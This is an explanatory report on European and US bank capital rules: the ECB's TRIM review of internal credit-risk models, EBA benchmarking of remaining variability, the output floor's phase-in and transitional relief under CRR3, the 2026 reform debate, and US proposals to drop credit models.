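Inspectors made more than 5,800 findings and graded about 30 percent of them as severe (F3 or F4). Severe findings were most common for estimates of loss given default (LGD). Among the investigations of lending to households and small businesses that covered LGD, 95 percent produced at least one severe finding about it, compared with 67 percent for probability of default (PD). For lending to larger companies, banks and specialised projects, the LGD figure was 96 percent.

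The ECB estimated that its limitations, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise RWA by 12 percent, or about €275 billion, on the models it had examined. At the 8 percent minimum, that requires €22 billion more capital. The banks' ratios of common equity to RWA fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. The median fall was 0.51 points, so some banks' ratios fell by much more.

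The €275 billion is an imperfect measure of how much the banks' models understated risk. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described it as the amount by which banks had been undercounting their RWA, and the ECB encouraged this reading with a press release saying that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". But the ECB imposed limitations only where it thought capital might be too low, so the limitations could only increase the total. Some also compensated for uncertainty rather than for a measured error. The ECB chose credit models partly because they seemed to perform badly, so the 12 percent can't be generalized to models it did not review.

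The figure also excludes repairs that banks had yet to make and changes they made before the inspectors arrived. GlobalCapital reported that Bank of Ireland, for example, raised the average risk weight on its performing Irish mortgages from 26 to 34 percent in anticipation of TRIM, lowering its capital ratio by 0.6 percentage points. Other banks asked to give up some of their models.

TRIM also relied on its own floors. Large companies and banks default so rarely that inspectors often could not work out how wrong an LGD estimate was. In several such cases, the ECB set the minimum LGD at the fixed value used in the foundation version of IRB. In a few cases where it also doubted the PDs, it did not let the model's RWA fall below the full standardised result, which is a tougher rule for those loans than the 72.5 percent output floor.

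These minimums affect how to read the ECB's evidence that TRIM made banks more consistent. In a simulation, the ECB found that the limitations considerably narrowed the spread of LGDs for large companies and financial institutions, especially on unsecured loans. Giving many banks the same 45 percent LGD will narrow the spread even if none of them has become better at measuring losses.

### What the findings say about the original approvals

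National supervisors had presumably examined and approved most of these models before the ECB took over in 2014. Mistakes as basic as averaging default rates the wrong way had either got through that examination or been introduced later and left uncorrected.

According to the ECB's final report, some findings arose because national supervisors had read the same requirements differently or because the requirements had been unclear. The standard had also tightened, since the ECB's inspectors worked from a new guide based partly on EBA guidelines that were not yet binding. A model could therefore have met its national supervisor's expectations but failed the ECB's.

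The early version of that guide, the ECB's *Guide for the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)*, was blunter about the banks, blaming variability on inappropriate modelling that "takes advantage of the freedom granted by the current regulation". Both explanations can be true, since an unclear rule leaves a bank several defensible choices and a reason to prefer the one that requires the least capital. TRIM cannot show how often banks did this deliberately, because inspectors tested whether models complied with the rules, not why some did not comply.

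### The cost in staff and time

The ECB says that even before TRIM, European supervisors had too few inspectors to handle banks' routine requests to approve new or changed models. The ECB completed the 200 investigations by borrowing staff from other inspections and hiring consultants, who made up as much as half of a typical team. GlobalCapital's *TRIM* reported that the project would use 15 percent of the ECB's supervision budget for 2017.

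Finding the faults then created more work, because a bank that makes a major repair to its model needs approval for the new version. The ECB therefore expected the shortage of inspectors to get worse in 2020 and 2021, so it planned to add staff, review less important models more lightly and reduce the number of models.

A second repair programme added to the queue. In 2016 the EBA set out common rules for IRB models, covering what counts as a default, how to estimate PD and LGD, and how to treat collateral and guarantees. Banks were supposed to make most of the changes by January 2022. In its report on the 2025 benchmarking exercise, the EBA (2026) says that a significant share of important models now broadly comply, but that some banks were still using partly non-compliant ones in September 2025. Supervisors did not expect the models for some portfolios to be fully repaired until sometime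 in 2026. Some banks had finished their changes and were waiting for permission to use the revised models.

The output floor needs far less of this labour, because a supervisor has to check that the bank has applied the standardised weights correctly, but not whether its models are any good. It has not been quicker to introduce, though. The floor dates from 2017 and will not reach 72.5 percent in the EU until 2030.

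### How much variability remains

The EBA measures the remaining differences in a yearly benchmarking exercise, for which banks using the IRB approach submit their estimates. It ranks banks by their average PD or LGD for a type of loan and measures the gap between, for example, the banks a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. It tracks the same banks over time, so that banks joining or leaving do not distort the trend.

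The spread of PDs has narrowed. The range that contains nearly all banks' average PDs for companies shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. But the range for the middle half of banks hardly changed, so the improvement came from outliers moving closer to the rest. PDs for mortgages and for loans to other banks also converged. The improvement may have slowed, since the EBA (2025) had reported a year earlier that the variability of RWA for credit risk was stable.

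LGDs show no clear trend. At the end of 2024, a tenth of banks had an average mortgage LGD of about 10 percent or less, and another tenth averaged about 29 percent or more. With the same PD, the second group would need nearly three times as much capital. Differences in collateral and insolvency law must account for some of this gap. But when the EBA tested whether banks with less collateral behind their company loans reported higher LGDs, the amount of collateral explained only 15 percent of the variation.

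The EBA also sorted banks by their actual default rates over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher PDs on average, but the groups overlapped so much that the EBA concluded risk alone did not seem to justify the differences.

The EBA asks each bank's supervisor to judge which of the bank's estimates are wrong. Supervisors considered almost half the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they found around 10 to 13 percent of estimates too low without a good reason, while the share that was too high without a good reason rarely exceeded 5 percent. The remaining errors therefore still tend to reduce the capital banks must hold.

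Other results in the same report favour the banks. Average PDs are now higher than the ten-year default rate for every type of loan. Behn and colleagues found the reverse in Germany for 2008 to 2012, although the ten years to 2024 did not include a crisis like that of 2008. Default rates on most household lending have also risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs.

Banks also estimate PDs and LGDs for their accounts, under looser rules, and those estimates usually vary more from bank to bank. For company loans under the advanced version of IRB, the standard deviation of banks' average PDs is 74 percent of the mean in their accounts and 40 percent in their capital calculations. Accounting estimates are meant to react more to the current economy, which explains part of the gap, but the tighter rules for capital estimates probably explain some of it too.

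### Has repair made the floor unnecessary?

The ACPR official in Alexander's December 2026 report argued that TRIM and the repairs to credit models had already tackled the variability in RWA. But French supervisors had earlier treated the floor as part of the remedy. In 2021 the ACPR's chair, François Villeroy de Galhau, told a committee of France's National Assembly that France should put the whole 2017 agreement into law and apply the floor in a "reasonable" way. The ACPR (2024) described the floor as one of three complementary ways to strengthen confidence in internal models, alongside better standardised approaches and limits on the use of models. TRIM had ended three years before that, so only the later repairs could have since reduced the need for the floor.

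Arnal and Lannoo disagree, arguing that model-by-model review needs a backstop because material variability persisted even after intensive supervision. The Basel Committee studies they describe in support date from 2013 and 2016, before the first TRIM inspection, so they cannot show what persisted after it. The EBA's 2026 report is better evidence for their claim.

The French official would have to show more than a fall in variability to win the argument. The remaining differences would have to match real differences in risk, and the EBA's comparison with default rates suggests that many do not. The repaired models would also have to stay accurate in a severe recession, and most have not yet been tested in one. Supervisors would have to keep inspecting the models, because a lower risk estimate would still reduce the capital a bank must hold after the repairs.

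The case for the floor also has a gap, since its defenders have not shown that it raises requirements at the banks whose estimates are too low. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* puts the increase in RWA at about €500 billion, nearly twice TRIM's correction. That size does not settle the question, because a perfectly accurate model of a very safe loan book would also produce RWA far below the standardised figure. A better test would be whether the 33 banks that the EBA expects the floor to bind are the ones whose supervisors found unjustifiably low estimates. Outsiders cannot check this, because the EBA publishes those judgements by type of loan rather than by bank.

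Repair and the floor also catch different mistakes. A bank whose modelled RWA is 80 percent of the standardised figure is above the floor even if its models are bad, and only an inspection would reveal the problem. Inspection works best where defaults are common enough to test an estimate, as with loans to households. Where defaults are rare, the ECB itself had to resort to fixed values.

The stronger reason to add a floor is that supervisors can fail too. Models with serious faults stayed in use for years under supervisors who were supposed to check them, until the ECB sent in new inspectors with a common method. A floor on total risk-weighted assets limits the damage from such a lapse, even if nobody has noticed it.

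## How has the EU delayed and softened the floor since 2017?

Under the December 2017 agreement, the output floor was to start in January 2022 and reach its full level of 72.5 percent in January 2027. The EU introduced it in January 2025 and, under current EU law, will reach the full level in January 2030. Until the end of 2032, the law also lets banks calculate the floor with lower standardised risk weights for many mortgages and company loans. The European Commission plans to propose further changes in early 2027.

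In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, GHOS moved the floor's dates back by a year worldwide so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. The EU's own lawmaking added another two years. Banks and authorities disagreed about which capital requirements the floor should affect, and about whether it should apply to every bank or only to a banking group as a whole.

In its August 2019 advice to the Commission, the EBA took the stricter view on both points. It recommended applying the floor to all capital requirements, including those that only the EU imposes, and at every level of a banking group.

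### The parallel stack

EU banks have to meet several requirements on top of the Basel minimums and buffers. Supervisors set a Pillar 2 requirement, and national authorities can add one buffer against systemic risk and another for banks that are important to the domestic economy. Each is a percentage of RWA, so when the floor raises a bank's RWA, the bank needs more capital to meet them.

Banks wanted to prevent that with a design called the parallel stack. A bank would calculate its requirement twice, once by applying only the Basel percentages to its floored RWA and once by applying all the percentages to its modelled RWA. It would have to hold the larger amount.

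Take the Basel Committee's imaginary bank, with modelled RWA of 76 and floored RWA of 101.5. Suppose it faces Basel requirements of 10.5 percent (the 8 percent minimum plus the 2.5 percent buffer) and EU additions of 3 percent:

| Calculation | Percentage | RWA | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 13.5% | 76 | 10.26 |
| Floor on all requirements | 13.5% | 101.5 | 13.70 |
| Floor on the Basel requirements only | 10.5% | 101.5 | 10.66 |

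Under the parallel stack, the bank would need the larger of 10.26 and 10.66, so the floor would raise its requirement by 4 percent. If the floor applied to everything, the increase would be 34 percent.

This has much the same effect as lowering the 72.5 percent. With these requirements, the floor would bind only if a bank's modelled RWA were below about 56 percent of the standardised figure, and that threshold would fall as the EU additions rose. If a supervisor lost confidence in the imaginary bank and added another percentage point under Pillar 2, the bank would need 11.02 on its modelled RWA, and the floor would no longer bind. The floor would therefore tend to have the least effect on banks whose supervisors had demanded the most extra capital, although those banks would at least be holding that capital.

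*Basel Output Floor* (Le Bret, Rard and colleagues, 2021) sets out the legal case for the parallel stack. The EBF commissioned the memorandum from four law firms. Under the Basel text, banks must use floored RWA when checking whether they meet the requirements it lists, which do not include the EU's additions. The firms argued that applying the floor to those additions too would be gold-plating, the usual Brussels term for adding rules that a standard does not require. This reading is defensible because under the parallel stack a bank would always hold at least the Basel minimum on its floored RWA. The EBA, however, had read the same agreement as pointing towards a wide use of the floor.

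Le Bret and colleagues also argued that the EU's additions differ from bank to bank, so applying the floor to them would not make banks easier to compare. But investors compare capital ratios, which depend on whether a bank divides its capital by floored or unfloored risk-weighted assets (RWA). Under the memorandum's plan, banks would have kept using the unfloored ratio for the EU's additions and published the floored figures as well, so investors would have had two ratios for the same bank.

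Their complaint that the floor and Pillar 2 count some of the same risks twice is stronger. But it doesn't apply to the systemic buffers, which protect the wider economy and have little to do with errors in a bank's models.

The memorandum also relied on 2016 statements by the EU's finance ministers and the European Parliament opposing a significant rise in overall capital requirements. Le Bret and colleagues treated these as a mandate and argued that Parliament's resolution had legal force. Banks had welcomed that wording during the Basel negotiations, and five years later it gave them an argument for narrowing what had been agreed.

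The ECB publicly objected to the parallel stack. Andrea Enria, then its top supervisor, warned lawmakers that departing from an international agreement would put the EU's reputation at risk, according to GlobalCapital's *Enria warns EU lawmakers against ‘creative approaches’ to Basel III*. In 2021, central banks and supervisors from several EU countries wrote jointly to the Commission in favour of applying the agreement in full.

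Banks lost this argument. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) used a single floored total for all requirements, and so did the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), known as CRR3. Its Article 92 uses the Basel formula for that total. If the floor changes a bank's total, the bank must also publish its capital ratios without the floor.

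The EU's legislators accepted evidence that internal models are biased as a reason for the floor. The law's preamble cites post-crisis analysis showing that the models tend to underestimate risk, especially for certain kinds of exposure, and so tend to produce too little capital. The Basel Committee had stated its aim less bluntly, as reducing variability.

### Groups and subsidiaries

Banks did better, at first, on which companies within a group the floor should cover. The Commission proposed to apply it only to the group as a whole, which makes the floor milder because high RWA in one part of the group can offset low RWA in another. This approach also affects where the group has to keep its capital.

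Suppose the imaginary bank is a group with a subsidiary abroad. The subsidiary holds the loans in classes A and B, and the parent holds everything else:

| | Modelled RWA | Standardised RWA | RWA with a floor on each company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidiary | 50 | 112 | 81.2 |
| Parent | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 107.2 |

A floor on the group alone gives 101.5, so applying it to each company adds 5.7. The first row matters more to the country where the subsidiary operates. With only a group floor, the subsidiary could report RWA of 50 and meet the 8 percent minimum with capital of 4, while the parent held the rest of the group's capital. With its own floor, the subsidiary would need capital of about 6.5.

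Countries that host many foreign subsidiaries fear that a parent bank in trouble would not send money to those subsidiaries, while countries that are home to large banking groups would rather let them move capital freely. The Risk.net article *EU lawmakers’ demand for local capital floors alarms banks* reported that banks were alarmed when lawmakers pressed for local floors.

The final law mostly follows the stricter view and applies the floor at every level of a banking group, so that capital is available where savers need protection. But a member state may exempt banks that belong to a domestic group, provided the parent in that country meets the floor for that group as a whole. France can therefore exempt the French subsidiaries of a French group, but Italy cannot exempt an Italian bank whose only parent is in France.

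The compromise did not end the dispute. On 27 June 2023, the day negotiators reached a provisional deal, the Commission promised a broad assessment of the banking system that would include the floor and the level at which it applies. Before any EU bank had applied the floor, the European Parliament and Council wrote a similar review into CRR3, with a report due by the end of 2028.

### The phase-in and the temporary relief

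CRR3 starts the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and raises it by five percentage points a year to 70 percent in 2029, then to 72.5 percent in 2030. These steps are the same as in the 2017 deal, but three years later. Until the end of 2029, a bank may also limit its floored RWA to 125 percent of what it would be without the floor, as banking.vision's *CRR III* explains. Basel had left that limit to national supervisors' discretion.

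The phase-in changes the percentage. Article 465 also changes the standardised RWA that the percentage multiplies, through two main kinds of transitional relief:

- **Companies without a credit rating.** Until the end of 2032, a bank may use a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100 percent in the floor calculation if its own model puts the company's PD at 0.5 percent or less.
- **Mortgages.** If the member state agrees, a bank may use 10 percent instead of 20 percent for the part of a loan up to 55 percent of the house's value, until the end of 2032. For the part between 55 and 80 percent, it may use 45 percent instead of 75 percent until the end of 2029, and then a weight that rises in steps to 67.5 percent in 2032.

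For the €200,000 mortgage on a house worth €280,000, the normal weights give standardised RWA of €65,300. The relief cuts that to €36,100 until the end of 2029. The figure then climbs to €46,450 by 2032 and jumps back to €65,300 in 2033.

To see what this does to a whole bank, suppose that all the imaginary bank's class A loans are mortgages like this one, and that class B consists of loans to unrated companies that qualify for the relief. The relief reduces the bank's standardised RWA from 140 to 93 until 2029. As the mortgage weights rise, the total reaches 106 in 2032, and it returns to 140 in 2033. Its modelled RWA stays at 76 throughout:

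| Year | Floor | RWA the bank must use without relief | RWA the bank must use with relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 50% | 76 | 76 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 76 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 76 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 76 |
| 2029 | 70% | 95 (with the 125 percent limit) | 76 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 76 |
| 2031 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 76 |
| 2032 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 76.6 |
| 2033 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

With the relief, the floor has almost no effect on this bank for eight years, and then its RWA jumps by nearly a third when the relief ends. This is an extreme example, since no real bank's loans would all qualify. But the EBA's projections of EU banks' capital shortfall follow the same pattern, with nearly all of it appearing only after the relief ends.

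CRR3 includes smaller concessions too. Temporary relief in the floor calculation also covers derivatives and securitisations, and some high-quality loans to finance assets such as ships and aircraft get a reduced standardised risk weight until the end of 2032. Another concession, with no end date, applies in countries where most home loans are backed by a guarantor and the bank takes no mortgage. Banks there may treat these loans as mortgages if the guarantor is strong enough, which closely fits the French system.

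### How well do the conditions work?

The two main kinds of relief use different tests to pick out safe loans. To use the mortgage relief, a bank must show that its yearly losses on the safest part of its home loans averaged no more than 0.25 percent of all its outstanding home loans over the last eight years. It must also have a claim on the borrower's other assets and income, and its supervisor must verify that both conditions are met. Because the test uses past losses, a bank cannot pass it by forecasting more optimistically, but eight good years may not show much about losses in a severe housing crash.

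The relief for companies depends on the bank's own PD. For a €1 million loan at a bank bound by the full floor, a PD of 0.51 percent means a standardised weight of 100 percent and €58,000 of capital at the 8 percent minimum. A PD of 0.50 percent means a weight of 65 percent and €37,700 of capital. A difference of 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small to verify, therefore lowers the requirement by €20,300. A bank whose modelled requirement is well below the floor otherwise has no reason to understate a PD, but this relief gives it one when the PD is near the 0.5 percent threshold.

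The deadline for the company relief is also a problem. In the preamble to CRR3, the European Parliament and Council say that the transitional period should give public or private schemes time to rate many more EU companies. By 2033, banks could then look up ratings for much of their company lending and would no longer need the relief.

But the relief weakens the incentive to get a rating. The EU sorts rated companies into six steps of credit quality, and the third is the lowest that counts as investment grade. According to Ashurst, a law firm, companies on that step have a standardised weight of 75 percent. An unrated company with a PD of 0.5 percent or less has a weight of 65 percent. If such a company paid for a rating and landed on the third step, the capital its bank needed for a €1 million loan under the full floor would rise from €37,700 to €43,500. Companies that expect one of the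 best ratings can still benefit, and companies may want a rating for other reasons, such as issuing bonds. But the relief leaves banks better off if many of their ordinary, fairly safe borrowers stay unrated.

The preamble suggests one solution: national central banks could rate companies themselves. These ratings would not depend on the lending bank's model, so they could make the standardised weights more finely graded without weakening the floor as an independent check. Under Article 465, the EU's banking and securities authorities are due to report on this option, along with credit scoring and private ratings, by July 2029.

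### Reopening the law in 2026

CRR3 requires the EBA to report on the relief for mortgages by the end of 2028 and on the relief for unrated companies in 2029. The Commission may then propose changes by the end of 2031. Any extension needs a supporting evaluation and can last no more than four years.

The Commission opened a consultation on the competitiveness of EU banks, including the floor, before those reports came out. This was early in 2026, when the floor had just risen to 55 percent. It had bound hardly any banks by then, so the consultation could draw on forecasts of its effects but little experience of them.

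In its reply to the consultation, the French Banking Federation (2026) asked the EU to make the relief permanent through a fast-track procedure. It argued that banks provide around three quarters of the financing for European businesses and households and could use any freed capital quickly. Two months later, the federation listed the same request first among its proposals and suggested that the EU might also revise the underlying risk weights. The EBF also asked for longer relief and wanted the floor to apply only at group level.

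The relief runs until the end of 2032, but banks have a reason to want an early decision. A bank that grants a 20-year mortgage in 2026 may hold it for 14 years after the relief ends, so the weights that apply after 2032 already affect what the loan will cost the bank. A firm commitment to let the relief expire would remove the uncertainty just as well, but banks did not ask for that.

Spain, France and Italy made similar points in a joint paper, according to Agence Europe's *Madrid, Paris and Rome say competitiveness of banking sector depends on rules*. They called for the EU to reassess the level at which the floor applies, and the treatment of mortgages and certain company loans. They said that €225 billion of capital instruments was stuck in the foreign subsidiaries of cross-border groups. They also wanted the Commission to have the power to adjust bank rules itself, "in a targeted and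 temporary manner", in areas that the law would define in advance. The three governments said they were not asking for deregulation.

The European Commission published its conclusions on 17 July 2026 in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking*, which promises "clear proposals" on the floor and on its relief for unrated companies and mortgages, but does not commit to any particular change. It lists the points in dispute as the floor's percentage, whether it applies to banking groups or individual banks, which risks it covers, and how it interacts with the standardised approach.

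The Commission argues for changing the floor because European companies depend heavily on bank loans and mostly have no ratings, and because other jurisdictions have delayed or abandoned parts of the Basel agreement. The United States, for example, proposed in March 2026 to do without the floor. The Commission does not claim that the floor has already damaged lending, and it says EU banks have strong capital positions and are as profitable as they were before the 2008 crisis.

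The Commission defended the floor after the 2017 deal, but its position has since shifted. It now calls the treatment of unrated companies a structural challenge, whereas CRR3 treated it as a gap that new ratings would fill. It will therefore assess whether banks could do without external ratings for these companies altogether, although it concedes that this could discourage companies from getting rated and leave banks and investors with less information.

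The Commission also says the EU gold-plated the Basel standards by applying them at all levels of a group and to all banks. Le Bret and colleagues used the same term in 2021 for applying the floor to the EU's additional requirements. The Commission now wants cross-border groups to manage more of their capital centrally, with safeguards for the countries that host their subsidiaries. Extending this to the floor would bring back the group-level approach that the Commission first proposed in 2021.

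The Commission is more cautious about mortgages. It warns that measures to increase mortgage lending may push up house prices where few homes are for sale, which would defeat their purpose. It also says any reform must preserve banks' resilience.

### A commissioner's hint and a split among supervisors

In an interview shortly after the communication appeared, Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, played down the idea of scrapping the floor. The Star's *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat*, a Bloomberg report, says she hinted instead at more temporary changes. She wanted to balance the economy's short-term needs against the longer-term aim of making companies less dependent on banks.

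Further temporary relief would suit that balance, because it would help borrowers now without formally accepting that most companies will never have a rating. It would also do little to get companies rated, for the reason given above.

Albuquerque denied that changing the floor would damage Europe's standing. "It's not Europe is doing something and everybody else is faithfully implementing Basel," she said. That is a fair description of 2026, but the EU's record was already mixed. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's version of the earlier Basel III capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades. In the preamble to CRR3, the EU commits to implementing the final standards faithfully but allows adjustments, which should be temporary where possible. Making the relief permanent would turn a delay in applying the standard into a lasting departure from it.

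Albuquerque also said that the Commission would need to talk to the Basel Committee and to the ECB's supervisors, who support the floor.

National supervisors disagree. In March 2024, the ACPR's *De Bâle III au paquet bancaire (CRR3/CRD6)* (2024) described the new EU law as "un accord final", a final agreement, much as the governor of the Banque de France had described the Basel deal in 2017. Wilkes reported that by October 2026 the ACPR wanted permanent changes to the floor. The American retreat gives it a reason to reconsider that it lacked in 2024. It also argues that repairs to the models have already dealt with variability, but those repairs were largely under way when it called the agreement final.

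The Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the push for relief. Finland's supervisor is doing so even though the country's largest bank, Nordea, is one of the two in Scope Ratings' sample that would have fallen short if the full rules had applied at once. The Dutch supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank, is open to other reforms. Its joint reply with the Dutch Ministry of Finance to the Commission's consultation, *Proposals by the Netherlands to simplify the banking regulatory and supervisory framework*, offers ideas for making European banks more competitive.

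### How temporary relief became a candidate for permanence

Some governments wanted permanent relief before the temporary version existed. In November 2022, when ministers settled the Council's position on CRR3, Denmark (2022) supported the floor's purpose but repeated its "strong preference" for permanent relief for real estate and unrated companies. It was worried about its specialised mortgage banks, whose loans had a record of low losses. Temporary relief let countries that wanted permanent relief and countries that wanted none agree on the same text, because each could expect to make its case again later.

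Delay has since helped the countries that wanted the relief to be permanent. In 2024 the relief looked like a reduction in a future requirement. Once banks plan around the reduced weights, its expiry looks like an increase, and forecasts now present it that way. The imaginary bank's RWA would jump from 76.6 to 101.5 in January 2033, and real banks can publish similar estimates. A supervisor who defends the original rule then has to argue for raising requirements, even though the law has not changed.

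The relief addresses a weakness in the standardised weights. If few companies have ratings in 2032, returning to 100 percent would penalise safe borrowers as much as it would have in 2025, so there is a reason for some permanent change besides lobbying. But if the existing relief for companies became permanent, it would continue to depend on the bank's own PD. Permanent weights based on central bank ratings or published accounts would avoid this, but they need preparation that extending the existing relief does not.

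The four-year limit on extensions offers less protection than it may seem, because the European Parliament and Council set it in an ordinary law, which they can amend by the same procedure they used to adopt it. They would need a new law to make the relief permanent, but they would also need one to extend it.

### Where the matter stands in December 2026

The floor is 55 percent and will rise to 60 percent on 1 January 2027. The EU has not changed Article 92 or the relief in Article 465. The European Commission says it will propose its measures in the first quarter of 2027, after an impact assessment.

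The floor will be only a small part of the package. The Commission also intends to replace its stalled 2015 plan for a European deposit insurance scheme, simplify capital buffers and resolution rules, and create a lighter regime for small banks. Some of these subjects have divided member states for a decade. *EU's plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles* (Wilkes, 2026) judged that the package might be too large and shapeless to produce results quickly.

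CRR3 took 31 months from the Commission's proposal to signature. At the same pace, a proposal made in March 2027 would become law in October 2029, three months before the floor is due to rise from 70 percent to its final level. The Commission could move faster by separating the floor from the rest of the package, which is in effect what the French banks have asked for. If lawmakers choose the longest extension the present law allows, the relief for unrated companies will last until the end of 2036, nineteen years after the Basel Committee agreed the floor.

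## Has any country taken the models away?

The EU took away banks' internal models for operational risk in January 2025, as the 2017 Basel deal required. Credit risk matters more, because lending produces most of a large bank's risk-weighted assets, and the EU, the UK, Canada, Switzerland and Japan have all kept the models for it. The United States has come closest to withdrawing them. Its regulators proposed to do so in July 2023, met fierce opposition, and proposed it again in March 2026 as part of a package that lowers capital requirements overall. The rule was still not final in early December 2026.

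### The American floor that came first

In 2010, seven years before the Basel Committee agreed the output floor, the US Congress passed a stricter one. Under Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act, known as the Collins Amendment, the capital requirements that regulators apply to banks generally "shall serve as a floor for any capital requirements that the agency may require". The Federal Reserve treats its standardised approach as those general requirements, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest banks therefore calculate their capital twice, once with the standardised approach and once with their own models, and must use the more binding result.

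Under the output floor, models can still save a bank some capital. Under the Collins Amendment, they can save it nothing. The Basel Committee's imaginary bank, with modelled RWA of 76, shows the difference. The current American standardised approach has no charge for operational risk, and it takes market risk largely from the bank's own trading models. If the other weights were the same as Basel's, the bank's standardised RWA would be 126:

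| Rule | RWA | Capital at 8 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 76 | 6.08 |
| Output floor | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Collins Amendment | 126 | 10.08 |

A better or more optimistic credit model would not help this bank, but a more pessimistic one could hurt it if the modelled total rose above 126. The total could rise that far at a bank with a history of large fines or frauds, because operational risk counts only in the modelled calculation. So American banks paid to build and maintain credit models that could raise their requirements but not lower them.

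Large American banks also had little chance to get used to lower capital requirements. Regulators did not let the first of them use these models in their official capital ratios until 2014, after the Collins Amendment had become law. A German bank that moved to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in 2007, by contrast, had years in which a lower estimated probability of default meant less required capital.

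Trading models, by contrast, fed into both calculations, so a low estimate of market risk reduced a bank's requirement, and the Collins Amendment did little to prevent this.

### The fight over the 2023 proposal

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed to end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks would have kept models for market risk, subject to a 72.5 percent output floor. The largest banks would still have had to calculate their requirements under the general standardised approach as well.

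The proposal came four months after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), it would have applied all of the new rules to every bank with assets of at least $100 billion, not just the largest. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the increase in capital requirements at 16 percent for the affected bank holding companies. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, gives 19 percent, which seems to be the figure for the largest banks alone.

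Banks' trade associations ran television advertisements warning that the proposal would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. They also complained that the agencies had relied on data they had not published, which could have led to a lawsuit. In December 2023 the heads of the largest banks criticised the plan before a Senate committee. The Federal Reserve's board had been split from the start, with Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voting against the proposal. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from Congress, the industry and Federal Reserve governors.

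In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revised plan that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent. It still would not have let banks use their own credit-risk models to calculate those requirements. The agencies never formally issued the plan. After Donald Trump's election, Barr gave up the supervision post but stayed on the board, and Bowman succeeded him in 2025.

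In 2024, regulators therefore had to cut the proposed increase in capital requirements by about half, but they kept the ban on credit models despite banks' criticism of it.

### What the March 2026 proposal removes

The three agencies issued the new version on 19 March 2026. Barr cast the only vote against it at the Federal Reserve. Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 version, sponsored this one.

The agencies' summary, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), says that "the advanced approaches would be removed from the regulatory capital framework". The advanced approaches are the American rules for modelling credit and operational risk. The largest banks would use a single "expanded risk-based approach", which sets credit risk weights by facts such as a mortgage's loan-to-value ratio or a household's repayment history, and applies a formula based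 on the volume of business for operational risk. Only banks with at least $700 billion of assets, along with some large international ones, would have to adopt it, though others could choose to.

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, wrote that the end of credit-risk models is the most significant departure from the Basel standard and makes American requirements higher than those of foreign competitors. *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, also describes the change as a break with other members of the Basel Committee.

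Banks would still make one assessment of their own in lending. American law bars regulators from basing risk weights on outside credit ratings, so the bank would judge whether a company is investment grade. If it is, the risk weight would be 65 percent, and a $1 million loan would require $52,000 of capital at the 8 percent minimum, against $80,000 under the present standardised weight of 100 percent. The 2023 version limited this treatment to companies with publicly traded securities, and the new one drops that condition. A bank could no longer lower its capital requirement by cutting a PD estimate from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, but it could still do so by classing a doubtful company as investment grade. The EU's relief for unrated companies creates a similar incentive at a PD of 0.5 percent.

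The single approach may also conflict with the Collins Amendment. Smaller banks would keep the general standardised approach, which would give a company loan a weight of 95 percent. A large bank could then need less capital than a small bank for the same loan to an investment-grade company. Chapman and Cutler find it unclear why the agencies think the law allows a bank to rely on the new approach alone. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, argued for keeping both calculations, partly to ensure compliance with the amendment and partly because two methods can catch different risks. If a court agreed that the general approach must remain the floor, the lower weight for investment-grade companies would not reduce a large bank's capital requirement whenever its total under the general approach was higher than its total under the new one.

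### Trading models, and a floor turned into a cap

The agencies would keep internal models for market risk and make them more sophisticated. The current models estimate value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed only on very bad days. The new ones would estimate expected shortfall, the average loss on those days, which gives more weight to extreme events. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the standardised method would be the default, and a bank could use a model only for trading desks with prior approval from its supervisor. Each desk would have to pass two tests every quarter. One compares the risk model's profits and losses with those from the desk's own pricing systems. The other counts how often losses exceed the model's estimate.

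So a bank would have to qualify to use a trading model, and could lose that permission for individual trading desks. That is stricter than the old regime. But the agencies left out the 72.5 percent floor, and Barr objected that they would instead use the standardised result as a cap on what a bank must hold in capital against market risk. Arnal and Lannoo likewise write that a supervisor could let a bank use the standardised figure where it is lower than the modelled one.

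The imaginary bank's standardised RWA for market risk is 4. The table shows what it would have to use for different model results, if the Basel floor applied to market risk alone (in reality it applies to the bank's total):

| Model's result | With a 72.5 percent floor | With a cap and no floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |

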